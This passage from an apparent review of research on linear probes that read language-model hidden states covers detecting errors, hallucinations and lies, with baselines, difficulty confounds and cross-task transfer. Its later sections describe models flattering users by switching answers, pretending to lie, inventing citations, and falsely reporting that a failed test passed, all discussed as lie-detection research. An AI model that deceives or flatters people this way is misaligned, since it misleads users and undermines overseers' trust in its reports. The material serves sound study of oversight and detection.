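Datasets that supply ready-made true and false answers can have the same weakness. Aiersilan's probes had AUCs of at least 0.997 on question-answering data from HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers came from ChatGPT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, reached 0.98 on HaluEval with a score based only on the words that a false answer shares with the reference answer. A detector couldn't compute this score because it wouldn't have the reference answer. The result suggests that true and false answers in HaluEval are worded differently, but not that Aiersilan's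 probes relied on the wording.

On HaluBench, where the prompt doesn't contain the correct answer, the word-overlap score was at chance, but the best supervised probes reached 0.91. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that none of 22 methods worked on RAGTruth, a dataset of responses based on retrieved documents, where every AUC fell between 0.43 and 0.57. This seems to be a result of their set-up, since they used only 500 responses, including the test set, and one of their probes had 49,164 inputs. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on thousands of responses from the same dataset and reached 0.894.

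### The model's own logit margin

To remove the influence of the written answer, Villuri and colleagues changed the task so that the model read the premises and a candidate conclusion, then answered only YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 candidates were valid. The others differed from a valid conclusion by a single change of meaning, such as an added negation or two swapped names. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and no feature of its answers could predict which ones were correct.

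The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the last layer's rescaled hidden state h with a fixed vector for that token. The logit margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO:

m = (u_YES − u_NO) · h

If the model has to choose between the two words, it outputs YES whenever the margin m is above zero. The margin is therefore a linear probe, with a direction the model already contains and a cut-off at zero. It needs no labels, so any trained probe should beat it.

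| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe, on new logical structures | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

In the smallest model, the margin was above zero for all 1,200 candidates and averaged 4.6 standard deviations too high, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. This is a threshold shift in the model's own output. Moving the cut-off to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The margin alone accounts for about 83% of the probe's lead over chance. In the 8B model, the probe's advantage was only 0.008. That model's accuracy dropped instead because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

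Two further experiments support the threshold explanation. Adding four worked examples to the small model's prompt moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. Accuracy rose to 82%, while the margin's AUC hardly changed (from 0.880 to 0.893). Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 variants with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Arbitrary letters caused a different failure, an inverted margin that no new threshold can correct. When "B" stood for a conclusion that follows, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options.

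Comparing the margin with the probe separates three cases in which a model's answers carry no information:

| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Move the cut-off |
| Concealed verdict | About 0.5 | High | Read the hidden states |
| No detectable verdict | Low | Low | None of these methods |

Only a concealed verdict fits the usual claim that a model "knows more than it shows". Villuri and colleagues found an example of the third case. In their task, an ant walks on a grid and the model must judge a statement about where it ends up. Every false position was the true end of some other path, so the model could not judge the statement from its wording alone. On paths of four to six steps, the AUC was 0.54 for the small model's margin and 0.58 for the probe. On paths of two or three steps, it was 0.59 for the margin and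 0.70 for the probe, which falls between the second case and the third.

A probe that can't rely on the visible answer can still use cues in the rest of the text. On the logic task, a probe on hidden states computed without the premises still had an AUC of 0.817, so many invalid conclusions looked implausible on their own. For conclusions that kept the same words but swapped two roles ("A tested B" for "B tested A"), its AUC dropped to 0.592, while the probe with the premises reached 0.915. These cases are therefore better evidence that the model had checked the logic.

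The probe's small lead in larger models can still be useful. On the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged, a probe trained on other structures was correct 63% of the time.

### What hidden states add to a strong baseline

A free-form answer has no single logit margin, but it has token probabilities, wording and length, and a researcher can also sample the model again to see whether it repeats itself. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined all of these into one baseline and measured how much its AUC rose when they added a hidden-state probe. The baseline had five parts:

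- which answer the model gave
- its length and format
- its text
- token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples
- the text of the prompt

They trained a separate classifier on each part and a final classifier on the five scores. To add the probe, they gave its score to the final classifier as well.

The experiments used two tasks from computer security. In the recall task, the model had to supply the catalogue number of a described weakness or attack technique, and a response counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. In the multiple-choice task, the probe read the answer letter.

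| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probe on the hidden states had its best AUC, 0.944, on the recall task, but this was also where it added least. A classifier given only the numbers Qwen had written reached 0.983. It could succeed by memorising invented numbers, because the same ones could appear in both the training and test data.

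The gain also depends on how much of the model's response the baseline includes. Llama often explained its multiple-choice answers, but the baseline at first included only the text of the chosen option. Once it included the full response, Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen usually wrote just a letter, and its gain barely changed.

Part of the difference between tasks that Li, Ma and Wang stress comes from the AUC's upper limit of 1. On the recall task, the hidden states closed about 14% of the remaining gap to an AUC of 1 in both models. On multiple choice, with the full response in the baseline, they closed 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama. By this measure, the hidden states contributed a similar amount in all four cases.

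A probe that reads the end of the prompt should be compared with a classifier that sees only the question, as in Kazei's study. On PopQA, the hidden states improved accuracy more for Llama-3.2-3B than for Qwen3-1.7B. The same was true on TriviaQA, where they added 21 percentage points for Llama and about 10 for Qwen. Llama refuses far more questions, and refusals counted as not correct, so its probe might have been detecting upcoming refusals. However, removing refusals reduced Llama's gain only from 21 to 18 points on TriviaQA and from 25 to 21 on PopQA. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and gained about 6 points on PopQA.

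A probe on hidden states might outperform Kazei's baselines only because hidden states represent the question's meaning better than word counts do. The improvement would then come from information about the question rather than about the model's own knowledge.

### Is the probe reading the question or the model?

A stronger question-only baseline uses another language model's hidden states. If Gemma's hidden states predict Llama's errors as well as Llama's own do, the probe on Llama has probably learned which questions are hard for models in general. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Masked by Consensus* on factual and maths questions, using hidden states at the last token of the question.

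On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal about one model's knowledge would also predict the other's success. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the same probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. The table gives the AUC of the model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers, for TriviaQA:

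| Model whose answers the probes predict | All questions | Questions on which the models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 |

The advantage didn't appear on maths, even where the models differed. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that any model can detect the structure that makes a maths problem difficult, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised.

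The factual advantage is real but small. The published percentages imply that a model's own probe had an AUC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the TriviaQA questions where the models differed. The comparison also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If that probe has partly learned when its own model will be right, this makes its predictions worse on exactly these questions. The same test would be worth running on Kazei's data by predicting Llama's correctness from Qwen's hidden states.

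Probes on prompt tokens can still score very well, and the best of these results include some controls. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks and probed the last token of each prompt. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. When Di Cicco used regression to remove any linear effect of prompt length from each entry of the hidden state, the AUC was still 0.842.

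This shows that the probe detects more than length, but it may detect only difficulty, since the tasks ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco didn't test a difficulty baseline. Suppose a third of the tasks were easy, a third medium and a third hard, and the model solved 85%, 30% and 5% of them. The overall pass rate would be 40%, as it was in the experiment, and a predictor that used only the difficulty level would have an AUC of 0.87. The real pass rates may have been less extreme, but this baseline would be easy to run. In Villuri and colleagues' writing task, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, outperformed every probe applied to the prompt.

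*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes how hard people find a problem from how often the model solves it. Probes on the prompt beat baselines based on word counts and length, but they predicted human difficulty better than the model's success rate. As the researchers raised GPT-OSS's reasoning effort, predictions of its success got steadily worse. That would make sense if the outcome depends on a long chain of reasoning that the model generates after the point where the probe is applied.

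In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to predict whether a model knows a fact, which a probe can legitimately predict from the question alone. They asked models about facts from Arabic Wikipedia, eight times each. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, and the probe's unknown facts were only those the model had missed all eight times. Before the model had written anything, the probes separated known from unknown facts with AUCs of 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length alone reached an AUC of at most 0.58, and the popularity of the subject at most 0.60.

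These results are strong, although excluding facts that a model gets right only some of the time made the task easier. As a control, Aijaz and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.5 at layer 0, before the model has done any processing. This control is weak because the last prompt token belongs to the chat template and has the same layer-0 vector in every prompt, so no other result was possible.

It is less clear whether the probes measured each model's own knowledge or the general obscurity of the facts. For two models from different families, the facts that neither knew made up 75% to 91% of the facts that at least one didn't know. The facts that both knew made up only 16% to 61% of those that at least one knew, so what a model knows is more specific to it. Testing a probe on another model's hidden states would show how much of the 0.953 depends on knowledge specific to the model.

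### Several attempts at the same problem

Difficulty can't help a probe that has to rank a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes this precise. Take all pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt, and let λ be the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. Then

pooled AUC = λ · AUC within problems + (1 − λ) · AUC between problems

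A predictor that uses only the question gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so its AUC within problems is exactly 0.5. Its pooled AUC can still be high. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, then makes ten at a hard problem and gets one right. There are 100 ways to pair a right attempt with a wrong one. A predictor that scores the easy problem higher puts 81 of these pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, and the other 18 are ties between attempts at the same problem. Ties count as half, so its pooled AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same problem.

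With one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled AUC contains no comparisons between attempts at the same problem. Di Cicco's and Sadasivan's experiments both had this design. A probe on the last prompt token can't pass the test in any design, because that token's hidden state is the same for every attempt at a problem.

The same effect occurs with groups broader than single problems. In Rathmayr and colleagues' data, some kinds of task produced unsupported statements more often than others. Their probe's AUC was 0.894 over all tasks together, but averaged 0.859 when computed separately for each task.

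Bulut applied the formula to a claim that the first few tokens of a model's reasoning reveal whether its answer will be right. The data were 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A predictor that ignored the solution and used only the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem had an AUC of 0.873. Bulut then rebuilt a published probe that reads the first four tokens. Its AUC was 0.849 when solutions to all problems were pooled, but 0.496 when solutions were compared only with others to the same problem. A probe trained on differences within problems detected only a small signal, mostly from three problems that the model rarely got wrong.

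These probes use hidden states from the start of the response. Probes that use hidden states from a finished answer do better. For example, Orgad and colleagues' probe helped choose among 30 answers to the same question. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measured AUC within programming problems and compared it with the models' own confidence. The paper mostly studied diffusion language models, which revise many positions at once instead of writing from left to right, and it averaged the hidden states over the response.

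| Model | Attempts (problems) | Probe | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-7B (diffusion) | 95 (19) | 0.842 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (left to right) | 448 (56) | 0.677 | 0.703 |

Both probes detected something about the particular attempt. To check that this signal wasn't just style, Miglani and colleagues made tiny changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared versions that passed the tests with versions that failed. DiffuCoder's probe still had AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two sets of problems. But the probes did no better overall than confidence measures that need neither labels nor access to hidden states. The comparison also slightly favoured the probes, because Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they reported.

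Comparing right and wrong responses to the same question controls for difficulty and topic, but a probe could still tell them apart using the visible answer or the model's confidence. Wrong responses may be shorter than right ones, for example, or contain less probable tokens. To check for this, a researcher can rank the same pairs of right and wrong responses using the final-token probe, a baseline that uses only surface features of the text, and the average token probability.

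A probe that fails this test but does well across questions can still be useful, because an estimate of difficulty is enough to decide which questions to send to a larger model or a human expert. But that estimate can't be used to choose the better of two answers to the same question, or to warn a user that the model has made a mistake on a question it usually gets right.

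## Testing on other tasks and wordings

A probe that separates right from wrong answers to trivia questions may be useless on maths problems, even if it works well on new trivia questions. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about why. Some conclude that a model represents truth differently for each task. Others think that models have a general truth direction, which probes trained on a single task fail to find.

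### Stop-token probes on seven datasets

Azizian and colleagues ran the most direct test of final-token probes, because the models wrote their own answers and the probes read the stop token. Three open models answered general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), questions about a passage (SQuAD), biology questions (BioASQ), simple arithmetic (SVAMP) and longer maths word problems (GSM8K). Another language model judged the answers.

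Probes worked on the dataset they were trained on, and probes trained on any of the three general factual datasets also worked on the other two. Most other combinations of training and test datasets did substantially worse, with the weakest transfer involving biology and maths. The pattern was similar in all three models, at the last layer and at three-quarters depth, and at the token before the stop token.

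Training on more varied data didn't solve the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially whichever dataset they left out. They also tried a larger classifier, in which a gate chose among 16 small neural networks. It did no better than the linear probe, even when they tuned its settings on the target dataset.

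They then asked whether a carefully chosen cut-off could keep the probe from accepting more than 30% of the wrong answers in a dataset it had not trained on. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off using wrong answers from known datasets, so that the probe would accept at most 30% of similar ones. A multi-task version also allows for differences between tasks.

| Cut-off | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
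|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The multi-task version met the goal but rejected three quarters of the correct answers. If each row described a single probe with normally distributed scores, the AUC would be between 0.63 and 0.72. This estimate is rough because the percentages are averages over different datasets, but it suggests that some signal carried over to the unseen tasks.

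### Are the directions really unrelated?

Azizian and colleagues argue that the probes fail because truth directions for different tasks are orthogonal. The cosine between probe directions was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, between which probes transferred well. Across pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.

These cosines are too large for the directions to be described as "orthogonal". A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. The hidden states in Qwen 2.5 7B have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so even 0.2 would be evidence of some overlap.

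Noise in the training data also lowers the cosine. In the earlier example of a difference-of-means probe with 1,500 independent dimensions and a best possible AUC of 0.95, two probes trained on separate sets of 1,000 answers to the same task would have a cosine of only about 0.47. A useful baseline would therefore be the cosine between probes trained on two halves of one dataset.

The comparison of sparse probes has a similar weakness. Azizian and colleagues retrained the probes with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The probes remained about as accurate, but most pairs shared less than 15% of the entries they used, compared with more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Two probes can detect the same thing through different entries, because when several entries carry nearly the same information, this penalty tends to keep only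 one, and small differences in the data can determine which.

Azizian and colleagues found stronger evidence in a third experiment. For each dataset, they combined the probe directions from the other six, using the dataset's own labels to choose the best weights. The combined probe still did worse than one trained on the dataset without this restriction, so the dataset's direction was not just a mixture of the other six.

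They also trained one probe on all seven datasets together. It did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes, and about as well as a probe made by summing those probes' weight vectors. One linear probe can therefore handle all seven tasks if its training data include all of them.

### Tasks that look alike

Probes can transfer poorly even between datasets that seem to test the same skill. *Confidently Wrong* compares FinQA and TAT-QA, two sets of numerical questions about company filings. FinQA requires several steps of calculation, while TAT-QA has shorter questions that more often ask for a figure in a table. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.79 across three models. Training on one dataset and testing on the other lowered the AUC by 0.07 to 0.16.

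The transferred probe usually did worse than simple signals from the model's output, such as its token probabilities or its verdict on whether the answer was true. It may not have beaten the random-weights probe described earlier, which reached 0.625 within FinQA. These probes averaged hidden states over the whole written answer, so reading only the final token can't explain their failure.

Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth and found that they transferred unevenly to HaluEval. The AUC on question answering was 0.84 to 0.94, higher than on RAGTruth for three of the four observer models. The AUC on summaries was only 0.64 to 0.70, a drop of 0.10 to 0.17 from RAGTruth, although RAGTruth also contains summaries. The high AUC on question answering may be partly due to the differences in wording noted earlier between HaluEval's true and false answers.

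New wording alone can lower a probe's score. Jayabahu used four prompt templates to test Qwen2.5-14B on a task where it had to infer a bit (0 or 1) that the prompt implied but didn't state. A probe trained on two of the templates scored lower on the other two than on new examples from the templates it was trained on, by 0.285 at layer 20 and 0.221 at layer 24. The new templates used different subjects, variable names and phrases for comparing quantities. This was one model on one artificial task, but the drop is large enough to suggest testing probes on whole templates held out from training.

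### Typos, translations and unfamiliar text

A fixed probe can fail on reworded text because its direction is wrong or because true and false statements have become harder to separate. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller and colleagues isolated the second cause by training new probes on each altered version of the text. They used ten models and four datasets of true and false statements or answers, and probed the final token. The alterations were:

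- one to five random typing errors
- stray punctuation, inserted as often as every five characters
- unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- translation into French or Spanish
- negation, with the labels reversed

On the original simple statements, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. Typing errors, stray punctuation and odd word order lowered it, and the loss grew as the text became less familiar to the model. Haller and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity:

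perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For OLMo, a model with public training data, statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

Familiarity doesn't explain every result. Translation hardly raised perplexity, but it reduced the AUC more than that small rise would predict. Negation changed neither the AUC nor perplexity, which fits the earlier explanation that probes fail on negated sentences because the direction changes while the signal remains.

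Some of the loss may come from the alterations themselves. A random typo in a chemical symbol or an atomic number can make a true statement false and its label wrong, although Haller and colleagues describe the alterations as preserving meaning.

The finding that the largest model was the least robust is also doubtful. Haller and colleagues measured robustness by the slope of the AUC against perplexity. For linear probes on the simple statements, the slope was −0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B and −0.46 for the 8B model. But the slope also depends on how much perplexity rises. If the AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.80 in two models, while perplexity rises by 60 in one and by 30 in the other, the second model's slope is twice as steep despite the same drop in AUC. Larger models usually predict text better, so their perplexity may rise less, and this alone could make them look less robust.

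These results set a rough upper limit on how accurate a fixed probe can be on misspelt statements. If a probe trained on misspelt statements can't separate the true ones from the false ones well, a probe trained on clean statements is unlikely to do better.

### Five kinds of truth, and two kinds of lie

The best evidence for a general direction comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Ying and colleagues assembled statements of five kinds:

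| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | "This is wrong", said of an action that is wrong |

The main model was Llama-3.3-70B. Ying and colleagues placed prewritten statements in its turn of a conversation, instead of having it write them, and gave the probes its hidden states averaged over the tokens of that turn. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and transferred well to the other four kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

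Two features of the experiment could make transfer look better than it is. Ying and colleagues chose the layer, the averaging and the type of probe by how well probes transferred among these same datasets. They also had one language model write the first four kinds of statement and then make the true ones false, sometimes by adding "not". If a third of the false statements contained "not" and none of the true ones did, a probe that detected only that word would have an AUC of 0.67 on all four kinds. Detecting "not" couldn't fully explain an AUC of 0.99, but it could contribute to it.

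Probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed on flattery, with the AUC of about 0.55 mentioned earlier. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then repeated them with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. In the honest examples, the user favoured the answer the model had already given. The model therefore agreed with the user in both cases, which differed only in whether it had originally given that answer. The result was much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so the failure wasn't caused by flattering answers that happened to be true.

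The format may explain part of the failure, because the responses were sentences such as "I believe the best answer is (D)", which look nothing like the training statements. Testing the same probes on ordinary wrong answers in this format would be a useful control. But format can't be the whole reason, because transfer was better in base models, which have not been further trained to be chat assistants. In a comparison that left out the ethical statements and used a stronger penalty, the AUC on flattery was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the further training moves flattery away from other kinds of falsehood in the hidden states.

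The other failure involved what they call expectation-inverted lying, the earlier case in which the model pretends to be dishonest and true statements count as lies. Probes trained on ordinary statements again had an AUC of about 0.55. The instruction seems to have removed most of their ability to tell true from false, because probes that still detected factual truth should have had an AUC close to 0 on the reversed labels. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lying and tested on ordinary statements showed the inversion described earlier, with an AUC of 0.28.

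Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all these datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. This probe can't simply be detecting factual truth, because it has to rank false statements above true ones to score well on the inverted examples.

### Why the ordinary cosine misleads

Ying and colleagues also examined why some pairs of probes transfer and others don't. For each pair, they calculated the covariance-weighted cosine introduced earlier, replacing the best direction with the second trained probe and computing the covariance matrix Σ from all the test data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test examples.

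Suppose one entry of the hidden state has a variance of 100, and 100 other entries each have a variance of 0.01. Both probes give the first entry a weight of 1. Training noise gives every other entry a weight of 1 or −1, independently in each probe. The ordinary cosine is then 1/101, or about 0.01, which makes the probes look unrelated. But the 100 low-variance entries barely affect the scores, so the covariance-weighted cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99.

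Real hidden states have a similar imbalance. Ying and colleagues estimate that theirs varied along fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of tasks, including pairs with excellent transfer. In a linear fit, it explained 56% of the variation in transfer AUC, while the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98%. Low cosines like those Azizian and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that two tasks have separate truth directions, although the poor transfer they measured is real.

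The R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it may seem, because if two probes give similar scores to the same examples and one ranks them well, the other must too. The measure also can't predict transfer to a task that has no labels, because the second probe needs labels from that task, and anyone who has those labels can measure the AUC directly.

The weighting does help to explain lopsided transfer, which an ordinary cosine can't do because it is the same in both directions. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's verdict on its own answers in two tasks, TriviaQA and MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another:

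| Training task | Test task | AUC | AUC of a probe trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | TriviaQA | 0.934 | 0.986 |
| TriviaQA | MNLI | 0.587 | 0.868 |

The ordinary cosine between the two probes was 0.13. If we assume the Gaussian model and treat each task's own probe as the best available, the covariance-weighted cosine is about 0.69 on TriviaQA and 0.20 on MNLI. These two values can differ because each is weighted by the covariance Σ of the task being tested.

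### From simple statements to questions, and from one dataset to forty

Bao and colleagues trained final-token probes on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, about six topics, using layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though they were weaker on "or" for three of the topics. They also worked on exam-style multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, on trivia, and on questions about a supplied text. Most of the answers were ready-made, but the model wrote the trivia answers itself.

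Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, as in their tests on negation, so an experiment in which a probe filtered trivia answers gives a clearer picture of practical value. Before filtering, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. This means it kept about 93% of the correct answers but also let through 65% of the wrong ones. If the probe's scores are normally distributed, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.78. The test pooled 20 sampled answers to each question, so some of the probe's performance could come from detecting hard questions.

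On MMLU, the transferred probes generally had higher AUCs than probes trained on MMLU, so training on the target task doesn't always produce the best probe. If the model doesn't know many of the answers, the target labels may poorly reflect what the model's hidden states represent, and simple facts could be better training data.

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether more varied training data would improve a probe's accuracy on other datasets. They used a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion parameters. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset and 54% on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task, including sentiment, paraphrase and arithmetic, and tested them on the same eight datasets, which covered summaries, short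 factual answers and sentence completion. Logistic regression was 69% accurate and a difference-of-means probe 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model whether each answer was correct. Logistic regression reached 79% when the training data also included the test datasets.

Variety helped far more than volume. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

The training data included long-answer versions of two of the eight test datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. This overlap doesn't explain the result, because the difference-of-means probe averaged 72% on the other six. A more serious concern is that the probe may have detected plausibility rather than truth. Three of the eight datasets ask for the most sensible ending to a story or sentence, so a direction that separates plausible from implausible text could do well on them. Liu and colleagues also read the outputs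 of selected attention heads at the last token instead of the residual stream, and they supplied all the answers rather than having the model write them.

### Comparing the experiments

| Source | Target task in the training data? | Who wrote the tested text | What the probe reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | No | The model | Stop token | Poor for most pairs |
| Azizian and colleagues | Yes | The model | Stop token | Slightly below specialised probes |
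| *Confidently Wrong* | No | The model | Average over answer | AUC lower by 0.07–0.16 |
| Ying and colleagues, five kinds of truth | No | Others | Average over response | Good |
| Ying and colleagues, flattery | No | The model | Average over response | AUC about 0.55 |
| Ying and colleagues, all datasets | Yes | Both | Average over response | Close to specialised probes |
| Bao and colleagues | No | Others, except trivia answers | Final token | Above chance |
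| Liu and colleagues | No, but related tasks | Others | Last token, attention outputs | About 70% accuracy |

The two papers seem to conflict largely because one emphasises tests on new tasks and the other emphasises tests on tasks in the training data. Azizian and colleagues emphasise that training a probe on six tasks doesn't make it work on the seventh, while Ying and colleagues emphasise that a probe trained on every task works on all of them. Both can be true, and when Azizian and colleagues train a probe on all seven tasks, their result agrees with that of Ying and colleagues.

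Whether a probe works on other tasks may also depend on who wrote the text. Researchers who supply false answers often produce them in the same way for several tasks, which gives a probe a cue that carries over. A model's own mistakes in arithmetic and in trivia probably have less in common. But this can't be a general rule, because Bao and colleagues trained probes on supplied statements, and the probes still worked on trivia answers that the model had written.

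The choice of token explains little of why some probes transfer better than others. Stop-token probes transferred well among the general factual datasets, while averaged probes failed to transfer between the two financial ones. Orgad and colleagues also found poor transfer even at the most favourable token. The layer is a more plausible cause. Azizian and colleagues probed only the last layer and one three-quarters of the way through the model, whereas Bao and colleagues and Ying and colleagues used layers around the first 40% of the model. Stacey and colleagues found that last-layer probes lose more performance on new data, so it would be worth repeating the seven-dataset experiment in the middle layers.

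### What a failed transfer leaves open

A failed transfer shows that one learned direction doesn't work on the new task. It doesn't show that no direction works on both. Suppose that in every task, the difference between the average true and false hidden states has two parts. One part, g, has length 1 and is the same for all tasks. The other has length 3, is specific to the task, and is at right angles to g and to the other tasks' parts. The noise has variance 1 in every direction. A difference-of-means probe trained on equal amounts of data from several tasks would then have these AUCs:

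| Number of training tasks | AUC on a training task | AUC on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

A probe along g alone would have an AUC of 0.76 on every task, but you could hardly tell from a probe trained on one task that g exists. Each additional training task strengthens g relative to the task-specific parts, while more data from the same tasks doesn't. This would explain why six datasets weren't enough for Azizian and colleagues, and why Liu and colleagues gained more from varying the training data than from adding more of it.

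Without g, every value in the last column would be 0.50, but a probe could still do well on all its training tasks by adding up their specific directions. So the success of joint training doesn't prove that the tasks share a direction either. Ying and colleagues extracted directions that worked across all their datasets, removed them from the hidden states, and found others that worked for only one kind of truth. They then added directions of both types to Llama-3.1-8B's computation while it answered factual questions. The specific directions raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones that the model uses.

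The most informative test is to add training tasks gradually, always leaving out the target task, and see whether the probe's AUC on the target task rises. A rise is evidence that the tasks share something, but that could be plausibility or a common way of writing false answers rather than truth.

A high score on the training task doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on other tasks. Bhandari and colleagues compressed Gemma-2-2b's hidden states to fewer dimensions, keeping those that varied most on TriviaQA, and retrained a small neural network to detect correctness. With a few dozen dimensions, the network kept most of its performance on TriviaQA. Transfer to PopQA held up with 256 dimensions, dropped sharply below that, and disappeared at 16. The signal that transferred was apparently spread across many directions that contributed little to performance on TriviaQA.

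*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows how to report a failed transfer. A general truthfulness probe had an AUC of 0.434 at telling invented citations from real ones, no different from a probe that used no labels. A probe trained on citations reached about 0.89. Before the experiment, the researchers committed to interpreting a result near chance as the general probe's failure to transfer, not as evidence that the model's hidden states lacked the signal.

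## Testing on models that lie, flatter or play a role

A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital may be mistaken or lying, so testing a lie probe requires evidence of what the model believes. The most direct control is to test whether the probe's scores separate lies from honest mistakes. Both are false, so a probe that detects only falsehood has an AUC of 0.5 on that comparison.

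### When a false statement counts as a lie

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, try to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes to be false. By this definition, a model that thinks Sydney is the capital and says "Canberra" to mislead someone has told a knowing falsehood, even though the answer is right. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

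- The conversation establishes the fact, for example when a tool reports that a test failed and the model then tells the user it passed.
- The model gives a different answer when the researcher removes the pressure to lie.
- The model could have done well on its training data only by learning the fact.

Anthropic uses the second kind of evidence, and has another model review any answer that changes under pressure.

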